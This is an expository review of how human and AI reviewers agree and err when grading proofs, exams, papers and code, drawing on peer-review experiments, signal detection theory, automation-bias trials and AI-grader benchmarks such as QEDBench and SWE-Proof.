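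Two graders gave the same overall grade in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40. It appears to be unweighted, since a kappa of 0.40 with 56.2% agreement implies 27% agreement by chance, close to the 25% that four equally common grades would produce. A weighted kappa would probably be higher, because most disagreements were by a single point.

Schmitt and colleagues examined the discrepancies and found that the second grader sometimes marked a sound solution as wrong because they didn't know that a theorem the AI cited existed and applied. They expect the problems' authors to make this mistake less often. That seems likely, but it means the test measured agreement between a specialist and a less specialized colleague, and two specialists might have agreed more.

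### Partly correct answers

An average can hide that reviewers disagree mainly about work of middling quality. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, tested this with biology answers from 152 Israeli high school students, who explained why smoking and anemia make exercise harder. An answer either earns or misses each of the ten points in the marking scheme. The study treats the marks of the expert who wrote the scheme as correct and counts how many of the ten points another grader marked differently.

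The other graders were a second human expert, three general AI models and a smaller AI model that the researchers had trained on scored answers from 669 earlier students. The researchers gave the general models written instructions and up to ten examples for each point in the scheme. The table gives the average number of points marked differently on the smoking question, for answers that the first expert had scored 0, 5 or 10.

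| Grader | Worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Specially trained model | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on complete answers but got more than a quarter of the points wrong on half-correct ones. GPT-4o, an older model, had the same weakness, especially when it saw only two examples. The specially trained model's accuracy dropped less on half-correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 was erratic, the best of the general models on smoking but by far the worst on anemia, where it marked an average of 5.57 points differently on answers that deserved no credit.

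The second human's agreement with the first did not clearly decline on half-correct answers, so such answers can be scored consistently, at least with a detailed marking scheme. But the two humans had scored some answers together years earlier, and they discussed the scheme again before the second began grading. That shared practice may explain some of the gap between the human and AI graders.

The measure counts differences but doesn't show their direction. A grader who wrongly awards one point and wrongly withholds another has made two errors, but the student's total is unchanged. The 152 answers are also spread over eleven possible scores, so each figure is based on few answers.

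Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting AI grade the very good and very bad answers and sending the rest to a person. But nobody knows an answer's true quality in advance, so the school would have to sort answers by the AI's own score. Some answers the AI scored 0 or 10 would deserve a middle score.

### Two committees for the same papers

Peer review provides the best-known human baseline for accept-or-reject decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on the 2021 experiment, in which the committees didn't know that anyone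 else was reviewing the same papers. The percentages and kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Percent agreement | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Acceptances that the other committee matched | 51% | 49% |

About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. This is still more agreement than chance would produce, since a committee choosing at random in 2021 would have accepted only 23% of the papers that the other committee accepted. Rejections were more consistent, and in 2021 only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected were accepted by the other.

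The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and the experiment counts these as agreement. Without these 118, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa falls to 0.31.

The committees' disagreement rate was lowest on the decision where their choices were closest to random. In 2021 they picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, with three in common. They disagreed on 48 of the 882 papers, or 5.4%, but random picks at the same rates would have disagreed on about 5.9%. As in the batch where most work passes, one verdict was much more common than the other, but here the rare verdict was acceptance.

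No other conference has measured this directly on such a scale. Huang (2026, *The Review Lottery*) used public review scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 21.9% instead of the experiment's 26.6%, so the true ICLR rates may be higher. One likely reason is that ICLR's public scores were recorded after reviewers discussed each paper, and discussion tends to bring scores closer together.

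A kappa of about 0.33 is a useful reference point for AI graders, but only for decisions similar to those at NeurIPS. The conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions and judges them on novelty and importance as well as soundness. Two committees can agree that every proof in a paper is correct and still disagree about whether to accept it. Reviewers who only had to look for errors might agree more, though the results from IMProofBench suggest they would still often disagree.

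### Agreement is not accuracy

If two reviewers pass all 100 proofs and 30 are unsound, each reviewer makes 30 false acceptances, yet their percent agreement is 100% and their AC1 is 1. Kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Now take two careful reviewers who each judge 90% of the proofs correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 81% of the proofs and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. They agree less often than the pair who pass everything, but each careful reviewer makes a third as many errors as a reviewer in that pair.

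Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers by their number of references. The committees would agree, but their decisions would still be wrong. Shared errors like this can be worse than scattered ones because they disadvantage the same kind of paper every time. The risk is greater when reviewers resemble each other. In Kim and colleagues' study, criticisms of the same paper by two different AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of comparisons, against about 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement between two AI reviewers may therefore reflect a shared habit rather than independent confirmation.

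Disagreement between reviewers sets a minimum for their error rate. If each item has one right verdict and two reviewers split on it, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. IMProofBench's graders disagreed on 33.3% of the logic marks, so at least one in six of those marks was wrong, assuming that each argument either has a logical fault or doesn't. High agreement doesn't set a maximum error rate.

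Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires evidence other than their verdicts. Cortes and Lawrence used citations, and found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores for 414 accepted papers and the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to gain more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at ranking strong ones. But citations measure influence, and an unsound paper can be influential. Planting errors in the work is a clearer test of whether reviewers can find them.

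### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence divided the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts. About 46% came from the quality that reviewers saw in common, about the same share from each reviewer's particular opinion of a paper, and only about 9% from some reviewers being generally more generous than others. Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers would therefore have removed little of the disagreement. The "particular opinion" share includes carelessness and different readings of the grading scale as well as real differences in standards.

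Showing each reviewer the other's reasons can reveal carelessness. A reviewer who missed a broken step will usually recognize it once somebody points it out. In 2021, the NeurIPS organizers did this for 203 papers on which two committees had disagreed, and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the person who had handled the paper called it a borderline case that could have gone either way. In 45%, they stood by their committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

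The 7% probably understates how often a committee had missed something, because people are slow to reverse a decision and those who answered may have been the more diligent ones. A second check is to give a reviewer the same work again some months later, since a careless reviewer will often contradict their earlier verdict. But careful reviewers can also miss things. IMProofBench's second reviewers could have read attentively and still not known the theorem they needed.

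A sign of vague categories is that two reviewers describe the same flaw but choose different verdicts. Kim and colleagues' instructions defined a criticism as correct if its main point was right and clearly stated, but the form described "not correct" as containing at least one incorrect component. A criticism with a sound main point and one wrong detail fits both descriptions. The scientists applying these definitions had no training session in which to notice the problem.

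Practice on shared examples can remove much of this disagreement. In the biology study, the two human experts scored about 5% of an earlier set of answers together, then another 20% separately. Kappa on the separately scored answers ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the ten points. But practice can also teach both reviewers the same mistake, so they may agree more without being more accurate.

Reviewers sometimes disagree even when they know the same facts and understand the categories in the same way. The mathematicians who argued over Aletheia's appeal to "standard comparison theorems" all knew what the proof contained. They disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, and more careful reading would not have changed that.

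Reviewers can differ in how strict they are or in what they prioritize, and a single statistic may not distinguish the two. Suppose Ana and Ben grade the same 100 proofs, agreeing to pass 60 and fail 20. If Ana passes all of the remaining 20 and Ben fails them, kappa is 0.55. If each passes 10 of the 20 that the other fails, kappa is 0.52. In the first case, Ana has a lower bar, and settling on a common bar would remove the disagreement. In the second, they are equally strict but object to different proofs, perhaps because Ana cares most about missing steps and Ben about missing citations. They would have to agree on what counts as a serious flaw or score missing steps and missing citations separately.

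## How human reviewers come to pass unsound work

A reviewer who passes an unsound proof may have missed the flaw, or may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter enough. The verdict is the same either way, but a reviewer who misses flaws needs more time, more knowledge or a better way of reading, while one who sees and accepts them needs a stricter standard. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, provides a separate measure of each cause.

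### Discrimination and criterion

The theory assumes that each piece of work leaves the reviewer with an overall impression of how sound it is, which can be treated as a score. Scores vary because some unsound work looks convincing and some sound work looks doubtful. Suppose the scores for unsound work follow a bell curve, and the scores for sound work follow another of the same width, centered higher up the scale. The reviewer's discrimination is the distance between the two centers, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell sound work from unsound.

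The reviewer passes everything that scores above a cutoff called the criterion, which a lenient reviewer sets low.

Both quantities follow from two pass rates. Let *S* be the share of sound work that the reviewer passes and *U* the share of unsound work. Let *z* convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.96) is 1.75. Then

discrimination = *z*(*S*) − *z*(*U*)

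criterion = −½ [*z*(*S*) + *z*(*U*)].

A criterion of 0 puts the cutoff halfway between the two centers, and a negative criterion means the reviewer leans toward passing. Here are two reviewers who are equally good at telling sound work from unsound:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work passed | 96% | 76% |
| Unsound work passed | 40% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 2.0 | 2.0 |
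| Criterion | −0.75 | 0.29 |

Suppose a lenient reviewer and a strict one each grade 100 proofs, 20 of them unsound. The lenient reviewer accepts about 8 unsound proofs and rejects 3 sound ones, while the strict reviewer accepts 2 unsound proofs and rejects 19 sound ones. Strictness alone reduces false acceptances only by adding false rejections. The lenient reviewer makes fewer errors on this batch, about 11 to the strict reviewer's 21, but if 50 of the 100 proofs were unsound, the lenient reviewer would make 22 errors and the strict one 17.

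Only better discrimination reduces both errors at once. A reviewer with a discrimination of 3 could pass 96% of the sound work, like the lenient reviewer, and only 10% of the unsound work, like the strict one.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to job tests in which candidates check an AI's work. It suits these tests because a count of errors caught would make a candidate who flags everything look excellent. But someone has to know in advance which work is sound.

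### Estimating each reviewer's severity

When nobody knows that, a researcher can still compare reviewers with one another. Many-facet Rasch models, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimate how severe each reviewer is from a set of overlapping verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts the model is

ln [*P* / (1 − *P*)] = ability − difficulty − severity,

where *P* is the chance that the reviewer passes the work, ability belongs to whoever produced it, and difficulty belongs to the task. Peh and colleagues give the version for scales with more grades, which adds a term for each step from one grade to the next.

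Suppose a reviewer of severity 0 has a 50% chance of passing a certain proof. A reviewer of severity 1 then has a 27% chance, and a reviewer of severity −1 has a 73% chance. Once the model has estimated each reviewer's severity, an organizer can adjust for the luck of drawing a harsh reviewer. Severity can drift over time, so the estimates need updating.

The model measures each reviewer's severity relative to the others, so if every reviewer in a pool is lenient, their shared leniency will appear normal. The model also cannot show whether a reviewer notices flaws. General severity may explain little of the disagreement between reviewers, as in the 2014 NeurIPS scores.

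### Errors planted in research papers

Researchers can measure how many flaws reviewers notice by inserting errors into a paper. In the late 1990s, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports spotted a median of two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

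The experiment also varied whether reviewers knew who the authors were and whether they had to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of errors they found. But reviewers who didn't know who the authors were had about half the odds of recommending rejection. Hiding the authors' identities seems to have changed reviewers' threshold for rejection without changing their ability to detect errors, although the estimate is imprecise enough that the true difference in rejections could be close to zero.

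In a later, larger experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten.

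Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Many of the lenient verdicts therefore came from reviewers who had missed even this error. But some reviewers evidently reported it and still did not reject the paper, perhaps because they thought the authors could fix it.

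These counts probably understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the other seven. The experiments also can't measure how well reviewers tell sound papers from flawed ones, because every test paper contained planted errors, and a reviewer who rejected every paper on principle would have done well.

Training helped reviewers very little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and both kinds of training had only small effects on error detection. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

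### Deference to automated advice

People checking a machine's output may assume that it is right, a tendency called automation bias, whereas peer reviewers know that a fallible colleague wrote the manuscript. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. They made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

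| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 30% of cases. The figures are still worrying because they show how people respond to advice they have learned to rely on.

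Written advice from a chatbot can also mislead trained people. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the original recommendations, and half saw a version with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

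That gap is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, compared people working alone with people who could consult a chatbot. The 359 participants answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and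 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Those rates give a discrimination of about 0.6 and a criterion of about −1.1. The participants were poor at recognizing wrong answers and strongly inclined to accept any answer the chatbot gave.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published rates.

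| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong answers | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criterion | −1.0 | −0.8 |

People offered the money accepted slightly more of the good answers, whereas suspicion alone would have made them reject more. Most of the improvement was therefore in telling good answers from bad. Many participants evidently could have checked the answers without the reward and hadn't bothered. Even so, the rewarded group followed wrong answers more than half the time. People also chose when to consult the chatbot, and the questions were designed to mislead, so the exact figures won't carry over to other work.

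Not every experiment finds such heavy deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The key question was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, about 7% of all assessments.

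The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram figures, because its denominator includes every case in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. The experts had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway. Reviewers who work out an answer before reading the AI's version might get the same protection, but they would have to repeat much of the work.

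Warnings can help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a colored traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. The light may have worked mainly as a second opinion, and if so would offer little protection against a mistake that all the models share.

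### Fluent writing and correct answers

AI systems write confidently even when they are wrong, which may lead reviewers to accept unsound work. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. Shaw and Nave found that access to a chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their chatbot always sounded confident, so isolating the effect of confident wording would require a comparison with a chatbot that gave the same wrong answers hesitantly.

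*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A reader who can't assess an explanation may take its presence as a sign that the answer is sound. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

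A correct conclusion can also keep a reviewer from noticing bad reasoning. For example, someone might argue that all maples are plants and some plants lose their leaves in autumn, so some maples lose their leaves in autumn. The conclusion is true, and many readers will accept the argument. But the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion if "maples" is replaced with "pines". Psychologists use the term "belief bias" for the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

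The habit of checking only the answer is hard to break because a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning. In the earlier example, sound reasoning gave the right answer 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 50%. A reviewer who checks only the answer will pass sound and unsound work at those same rates, which gives a discrimination of 1.6. That is nearly as good as the two reviewers in the first table and takes a fraction of the effort, but it lets through half of the unsound reasoning.

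Evidence that a correct answer leads reviewers to pass unsound AI work is mostly indirect. Graders on IMProofBench agreed far more often about the end result than about the logic, so a hurried grader would be tempted to rely on the result. The experiments on AI advice can't settle this because they mainly used wrong answers. A better test would give reviewers correct answers, half of them with unsound arguments, and tell only some of the reviewers that the answers are correct.

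### Errors that are rarely there

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this with people searching images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cancer screenings or airport bags contain a target.

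The effect comes mostly from a shift in people's criterion for judging. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal, knowing what proportion was cancerous. As that proportion fell, the students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells and raised fewer false alarms, as people do when they become readier to say "normal". When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones.

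Reviewers can be right to become more lenient when flaws are rare. Suppose a reviewer with a discrimination of 2 wants to make as few errors as possible. When half the work is unsound, the best cutoff passes 16% of the unsound work. When a tenth is unsound, the best cutoff passes 54% of it, because most work that looks slightly suspicious is sound. With this new cutoff, the reviewer makes 7 errors in every 100 pieces of work, compared with 16 under the old one. But the new cutoff is best only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the reviewer should go back to the old cutoff, even though most work is sound.

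Fewer errors can also get through even as reviewers miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's rates, people missed a target in 3.5 of every 100 images when targets were common and in 0.3 of every 100 when they were rare. A team whose AI system improves may therefore catch a smaller share of the system's mistakes and still let fewer through.

Adding reviewers may not help. Epping and colleagues combined seven students' verdicts by majority vote, and in most conditions this reduced errors. When a tenth of the cells were cancerous, it made the misses slightly worse. If each person independently spots a flaw with probability *p*, a majority of three spots it with probability

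*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At 40% each, for example, the majority spots only 35%. Voting amplifies whatever most people already do, including missing things.

Feedback worked better when the practice examples included a higher share of targets. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Throughout the experiment, a fifth of the unlabeled images showed cancerous cells. Some participants also received practice images with the right answers, and half of these were cancerous rather than a fifth. Those participants missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabeled images. An organization could similarly slip extra flawed examples into its reviewers' work and reveal them afterward. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not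 improve detection over having two people screen each image.

The size of the effect in proofs or code is unknown, because checking a proof may take days while classifying a cell takes seconds. The effect is probably in the same direction, though. An engineer who has approved fifty good changes in a row from the same AI agent is unlikely to read the next one as closely as the first.

### Time pressure and lack of expertise

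Time pressure makes people less accurate, but doesn't clearly make them trust a chatbot more. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. Participants who consulted the chatbot under time pressure followed its wrong answers about as often as those with no time limit (72.3% against 74.6%). They followed its correct answers less often (67.4% against 80.3%), but the researchers found no reliable evidence that time pressure had changed how selective people were about which answers to follow.

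The time limit did make it harder to replace a wrong answer with a right one. When the chatbot gave participants under time pressure a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one in 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected it but still got the question wrong, perhaps sometimes because they ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. A reviewer who only has to pass or fail the work needs less time than one who also has to repair it.

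*Stuck on Suggestions* reports a similar result from the tumor-cell experiment. Under time pressure, the experts abandoned correct judgments at the same rate, about 7%, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. The analysis is descriptive and rests on only 38 such cases.

Expertise helps people resist bad advice, as the mammogram figures suggest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. But these people also have the most to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased output took away much of the benefit.

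Reviewers who lack expertise are worse at telling sound work from unsound work, so they can also reject sound work, as IMProofBench's second reviewers did when they didn't recognize a theorem. A manager who tells inexperienced reviewers to be strict will get more of these false rejections.

Review works much better when the reviewer already knows what the work should say. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can spot a wrong dose at once. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page reminds the doctor of what is missing.

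### When reviewers know that AI did the work

Some reviewers make the opposite error and mark work down because AI helped produce it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) summarize the earlier evidence in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*. Schilke and Reimann found in thirteen experiments that people trust those who disclose using AI less than those who don't. Gai and colleagues found that code reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. Nearly all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools themselves.

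Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a penalty like the one Gai and colleagues found. However, some participants may have overlooked the label, since it was part of a short message and the researchers didn't check whether everyone had read it.

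The author's rank did matter. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it carried a junior engineer's name, although they left about as many comments. An unsound change from a senior engineer may therefore be judged less strictly. The experiment studied bias, and its published results don't include how many bugs participants found. But some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one.

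A label that only makes reviewers stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. It can help them better distinguish sound work from unsound work only if it also changes how they read. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, practitioners reported relying more on their own reasoning and less on tests when they approved AI-written changes. If those reports are accurate, the label is helping somewhat.

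## How AI graders err, and what happens when models are trained on their verdicts

An AI grader is usually a general-purpose language model prompted with instructions, the task, the work, a rubric listing what earns or loses marks, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, often with an explanation. It doesn't get tired or face deadlines, and it costs far less than an expert. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of setting up such a grader for essays, biology answers and attempts to get harmful output from a model. Giving the grader one plain rubric worked best overall, and splitting the rubric into separate criteria tended to make grading less accurate.

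Researchers test a grader on work that experts have already marked. The average difference between the two sets of marks shows whether the grader is generous overall, but a generous error on one answer can cancel a harsh error on another. Setting a pass mark and counting false acceptances and false rejections separately is more informative.

### Marking university proofs

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares expert and AI grading of proofs from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five AI systems attempted 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the results. Each proof got 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, where 0.9 meant a correct argument with a small oversight. Seven AI graders then marked the same proofs, with a prompt to be strict and return only a score. The researchers asked the graders for justifications afterward,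 so these may not reflect how the graders reached their scores.

In the table, 0.9 or above counts as a pass, and the experts' verdicts count as correct. The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptances, as a share of unsound proofs | False rejections, as a share of sound proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
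| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | About 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | About 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but partly because its errors canceled out. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. Llama 4 Maverick differed from GPT-5.2 Pro mainly in being much more lenient (a criterion of −1.3 against −0.5), though it was also somewhat worse at telling sound proofs from unsound ones.

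The graders often missed flaws in a proof's logical structure. One algebra proof assumed what it had to show, that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. The expert gave it 0.5, but all seven AI graders gave it full marks. Another proof, about ways of cutting a network in two, assumed that the network was finite, although the theorem also covers infinite ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all gave it full marks. The single AI judge in Theoria's planted-error test also missed hidden premises, more often than any other kind of error.

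Some graders gave credit to solutions that contained almost no work. One solution restated the theorem, announced that it would prove both directions and stopped mid-word. Experts scored such fragments 0, but five AI graders gave this one between 0.5 and 0.75. These scores are below the pass mark, so the table doesn't count them as false acceptances, but they would still matter if a developer used them as rewards in training.

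The direction of the errors also varied by field. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that leave out routine steps and AI graders don't. Part of the pattern may just come from the limits of the scoring scale. The AI systems did badly in combinatorics, which left plenty of room to score their proofs too high, while a nearly perfect proof can hardly be overrated.

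### Credit for physics that earned none

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 regrade 520 handwritten exam scripts from two stages of India's selection for the International Physics Olympiad and from a university quantum mechanics course. GPT-5.5 saw the questions, model solutions and official rubrics, but not the examiners' marks. It graded every script twice, the second time with instructions the researchers had revised after studying its first-round disagreements with the examiners.

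In the second round, GPT-5.5 gave some credit, typically about one mark, to 20% of the question parts that examiners had scored zero. It withheld some credit from 13% of the parts that had earned full marks. Even an unbiased grader would make some errors of both kinds, because a score at either end of the scale can only be changed in one direction. But GPT-5.5 was too generous on average for every type of question in both rounds. In the first round, the excess was by far the largest for written conceptual reasoning, at 13.3% of the available marks, but it fell to 4.3% in the second. For numerical questions, it fell from 4.7% to 0.7%.

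AI graders sometimes gave credit for plausible symbols, tables or diagrams when the physics was wrong, and for correct final answers with seriously flawed reasoning. Yu and colleagues' grader for handwritten calculus similarly gave undeserved credit to some explanations that followed the expected steps.

Vague rubrics caused some of the grading errors. One rubric allotted half a mark for the correct shape of a thermodynamic cycle but didn't specify which way the lines should curve. GPT-5.5 often gave the half mark to drawings with the wrong curvature, even though the model solution showed the correct drawing. It stopped doing this in the identified cases once the researchers specified the curvature. For a three-mark question on a quantum search algorithm, they replaced two broad criteria with five specific ones, and the average error fell from 1.1 marks to 0.4. They wrote these rubrics after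 seeing the disagreements and tested them on the same scripts, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new scripts.

Leniency does less harm when only the ranking matters. In both rounds, the five students GPT-5.5 ranked highest at the final selection camp were the five the examiners had chosen, though in a different order. With a fixed pass mark, the extra credit GPT-5.5 gave could have changed who passed.

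### A judge that rejects one submission in 200

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal specification for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, stating what a fix must do precisely enough for a program to check it. In the strictest tests, an AI agent has to submit its fix both in a language that the checking program can verify and as the Python change that would go into the project. Because the two versions might not do the same thing, three AI judges compare them and decide by majority vote. The judges rejected 24 of 4,987 submissions, or about 0.5%.

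That may be less lenient than it sounds, because every submission had already passed the project's tests and the formal check, so there may have been few mismatches left to find. The judges also rarely disagreed. They cast 87 votes to reject, at least 48 of them on the 24 rejected submissions, which leaves at most 39 for the others. If one vote had been enough to reject, at most 63 submissions would have been rejected.

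Whether 24 was too few depends on how many submissions were really mismatched. One way to estimate that is to plant mismatches, by pairing a verified fix with a Python change that handles one case differently, and count how many the judges catch. Another is to have experts check a random sample of the accepted submissions. If they found no mismatches in 300, the true rate among accepted submissions would very likely be below 1%. If they found six, there would be about 100 mismatches among all the accepted submissions, and the judges would have caught only about a fifth of the total.

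In a separate audit, Ma, Mikek and colleagues examined the tests rather than the judges, so their results can't answer this question. Working without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the issues. The pass rate fell to 58.2% after AI auditors looked for inputs on which its code behaved differently from the official fix. Nearly a third of the passing changes therefore behaved differently from the official fix, though such differences aren't always errors.

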